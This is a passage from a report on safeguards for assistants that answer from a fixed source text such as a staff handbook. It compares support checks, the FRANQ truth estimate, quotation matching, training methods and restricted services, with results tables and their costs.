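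Suppose the passages can answer 80 of 100 questions, and the check passes 60 answers. The passages support 54 of those answers. Precision is 54/60, or 90 per cent, and recall is 54/80, or 67.5 per cent. Recall falls both when the check rejects a good answer and when the model fails to write one.

The table gives the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, over about 11,000 factual questions. In all four columns, the prompt included worked examples and an instruction to reason about the passages before answering.

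| Model | No check | Model may say "don't know" | Check before answering | Check after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 56.7 | 54.7 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 63.8 | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Llama 70B | 66.4 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 67.7 | 72.3 | 68.3 | 72.5 |

Checking afterwards was best every time, probably because judging one particular answer is easier than judging whether any answer exists. But for the largest model, it beat a good prompt by only 0.2 points. Each check also used the threshold that gave it its highest score on the test questions, which slightly inflates the checks' scores. The main reason to add a separate check is that the builder can adjust the threshold. A hospital could reject every answer with even slightly doubtful support, while a museum could set a looser threshold for its guide.

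The builder also has to decide what happens when an answer fails. On a set of medical questions, half of which had no useful passages, replacing failed answers with ones from the model's memory improved Llama 70B's accuracy by about 10 per cent. This would be wrong for a handbook, because it replaces an unsupported answer with general knowledge. Passing the question to a larger model, which Filice and colleagues also tested, or declining it would suit a fixed text better.

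The evidence covers only questions with a single correct answer that appears in one passage, so it doesn't cover questions about a rule with an exception in another clause. A support check can easily pass an answer that misapplies such a rule, for the reasons already given for support scores, and it doesn't catch shallow answers either.

Checking also takes time. Drawing on a working system, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast and Faithful* that large language models can check an answer against a long document but are too slow and expensive for a live service. Small checkers are fast but can process only a limited length of text, so they often miss evidence past the cutoff. A short handbook largely avoids this truncation.

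### Estimating whether an unsupported claim is true

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, check for something else. Their method, FRANQ, estimates whether each claim is true rather than whether the text supports it:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

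A small checking model estimates how likely it is that the passages support the claim. For the case where they do, FRANQ uses the probability that the language model gave to the words of the claim when it wrote them. For the case where they don't, a program removes the passages and measures how probable the model finds the same words from memory alone. A few hundred labelled examples then help to turn these raw numbers into realistic probabilities. (For short answers, FRANQ instead generates several answers and measures how much they agree.)

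For example, an assistant might invent the claim "You must send in a doctor's note". Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that the handbook supports this claim is 0.1. If it does, the claim has a 0.9 chance of being true. If it doesn't, the chance is still 0.7, because many other handbooks have this rule. The estimate is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.72, so FRANQ would rate the claim as probably true even though this handbook has no such rule.

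Fadeeva and colleagues deliberately don't count a true but unsupported statement as a hallucination. A builder with a fixed text should therefore use only FRANQ's support estimate to decide what to present as the text's content. The truth estimate could still help with a labelled warning about employment law.

FRANQ's lead over other methods is small. The scores here measure how well each method singled out false answers, where 1 is perfect. On short answers, FRANQ scored 0.631 with Llama 3B, compared with 0.629 for the best simple measure of uncertainty. Its largest lead was 0.496 to 0.474, with Gemma 12B. On long answers, it scored 0.14 with Llama 3B, so most of the claims it flagged would have been true. With Llama 8B, a simple measure scored higher.

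The safeguard added 1.7 seconds to answers that took 2.2 seconds to write. It also needs the probability of every word, which a builder may not be able to get from a commercial model.

### Taking quotations from the source

Exact wording is the only thing a program can guarantee without a language model. The builder stores every clause or verse in a database under its number. To quote clause 3, the model writes only a marker with that number, and the program replaces it with the stored text. The model can still pick the wrong clause, but it can't change "may" to "will" inside the quotation.

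If the model writes the quotations itself, a program can search the source for each one, ignoring differences in spacing, capitalization and style of quotation mark. If a quotation isn't in the source, the program can send it back to the model or remove the quotation marks. This check would have caught the false quotation attributed to the sentencing guidelines in the *Farris* case. It needs a minimum quotation length, because a two-word quotation will match almost anywhere, and it will wrongly reject quotations with an ellipsis unless the program checks each part separately.

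*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) mentions a related method, CoCoLex, which makes a model copy from its sources as it writes. The paper notes that this suits only answers the model can copy directly from a passage.

Both ways of handling quotations cost almost nothing to run. Most of the work is in preparing a clean text, since a database will reproduce a conversion error or an old edition just as exactly as a correct clause. No published study seems to measure how much either method reduces misquotation in a working assistant, though the benefit follows fairly directly from the design. Neither method helps when the model quotes clause 1 exactly but misapplies it. Printing the neighbouring clauses as well might help the employee more than an exact quotation alone.

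### Training the model to follow the text

A developer can also try to train the habit of following the text into the model itself. Faithfulness-QA is a set of 99,094 training examples for this purpose, which a program made as follows:

1. It takes a question, a passage and the answer from an existing test.
2. It finds the answer in the passage if it is a name, date or number.
3. It replaces the answer throughout the passage with another item of the same type, from a list of 76,953.
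4. It records the replacement as the new correct answer.

One passage originally said that the Virgin Mary reputedly appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous at Lourdes. The altered version replaces Bernadette with Kiyomori, and "Kiyomori" is the only answer marked correct, so a model has to answer from the passage even if it learned the original story in training.

Ju and colleagues haven't trained a model on these examples, so whether they work is unknown. Some of the examples also have flaws. One places David Soul's birth in "Amritsar, Illinois", which could teach a model to accept nonsense. In another, the new answer to a question about an island group's currency is "Sri Lanka", but the altered passage printed in the paper still names the Maldives. The automatic check of 200 examples found no errors, but it covered only one of the two source tests, and the Maldives example comes from the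 other.

The builder of a handbook assistant may not need this training. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, strong models told to use only the document gave its answer every time. The training might help a small model that an organisation runs on its own computers. But it changes only names, dates and numbers, so it wouldn't teach a model to notice that clause 2 limits clause 1.

Training a model to decline has had mixed results. Joren and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 examples after changing a fifth of the answers to "I don't know". On one set of questions, the model declined to answer 12 per cent before this training and 1 to 2 per cent afterwards, while its wrong answers rose from 59 to about 75 per cent.

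*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) describes a more successful method, which trains the model on each question with supporting passages, with conflicting passages, and without any that support an answer. The trained models declined to answer when the search had missed the answer, and their accuracy didn't measurably drop elsewhere. Passages that are relevant but incomplete, such as clause 1 on its own, are still an open problem.

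### When the text itself is wrong

A model that always follows its text will also repeat the text's mistakes. Training on altered facts teaches it to reproduce even absurd figures, such as the misconverted interest rates in the Gujarat accounts.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* takes the opposite view of what a model should do. It also replaces the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, but it counts a response as correct only if the model declines to answer. Instructions alone didn't achieve this in the small models it tested. A developer can't train a model to meet both standards, because they require different responses to the same altered passage.

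What a model learned in training is often the only thing inside the assistant that could reveal such a mistake. One of the FRANQ experiments used GPT-4o to insert plausible errors into half of the passages. FRANQ worked best in that experiment when it checked even the claims supported by the passages against what the model had learned in training, scoring 0.813 compared with 0.782 for the best ordinary measure of uncertainty. This check works for dates and places that appeared in the training data, but it can't work for a private handbook, because the correct version was never in that data.

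For a public text, a builder could therefore have one model answer strictly from the text. A separate check would compare the answer with general knowledge and send any conflict to the person who maintains the source. A person would still have to keep the source current, as in the review process that TESSA's developers designed.

### Narrowing the service

The most cautious builders restrict what the assistant can write. A personnel department, for example, could write and approve answers to its fifty most common questions and have the language model only pick the one that fits. The model then can't invent a requirement for a doctor's note, but it can still pick the answer for permanent staff when a fixed-term employee asks. To prevent that, the department has to start the answer with a question about the type of contract. It also has to revise all fifty answers whenever the handbook changes.

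Referral to a person is useful only if it names the right person. *PassiveQA* (2026) has a refusal template that gives the reason, such as that the source doesn't cover the topic, and sometimes suggests a specialised source. A handbook assistant should go further and send the employee to her line manager rather than to HR. Every referral takes up someone's time, so frequent needless refusals add to staffing costs.

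YouVersion sets the strictest limits. Its Bible app gives no open-ended answers and uses AI only to find verses, which the app then displays. Readers get no explanations or summaries, and they may still misunderstand a verse read out of context. Restricting a chatbot only partly also has risks. New York kept its MyCity chatbot running when it could no longer answer many of the questions people had.

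No published test seems to compare what people do after a fixed answer, a referral and a generated answer. These restrictions make the most sense where a wrong answer would have serious consequences and the questions are predictable.

### Safeguards and failures compared

In the table, "helps" means the safeguard showed a benefit in at least one test, "mixed" means the results are weak or inconsistent, and "fails" means the safeguard misses the problem by design or in a test. "No evidence" means the safeguard might help but no test of it turned up. A dash means the safeguard isn't meant for that failure. The first two rows and the last one come from earlier sections.

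| Safeguard | Passage missed | Invented | Shallow | Misapplied | Outdated | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in the prompt | Helps | Mixed | No evidence | No evidence | – | More text to process per question |
| Searching for background questions too | No evidence | Mixed | No evidence | No evidence | – | Preparation, longer prompts |
| Declining when passages fall short | Helps | Helps | – | No evidence | Fails | Needless refusals |
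| Checking support after writing | Helps | Helps | Fails | No evidence | Fails | Time, some good answers rejected |
| Estimating truth (FRANQ) | Mixed | Mixed | – | No evidence | Mixed | About 1.7 seconds, access to word probabilities |
| Quotations from a database, or string match | – | No evidence | – | – | – | Preparing a clean text |
| Training on altered facts | – | No evidence | – | – | No evidence, could make it worse | Training, repeats errors in the text |
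| Training to decline | Mixed | Mixed | – | No evidence | – | Training, possible loss of accuracy |
| Asking the user for missing facts | – | – | No evidence | No evidence | – | Longer conversations |
| Fixed answers written by staff | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Writing and updating every answer |
| Referral to a person | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Staff time |
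| Human review of updates | – | – | – | – | No evidence | Staff time, delay |
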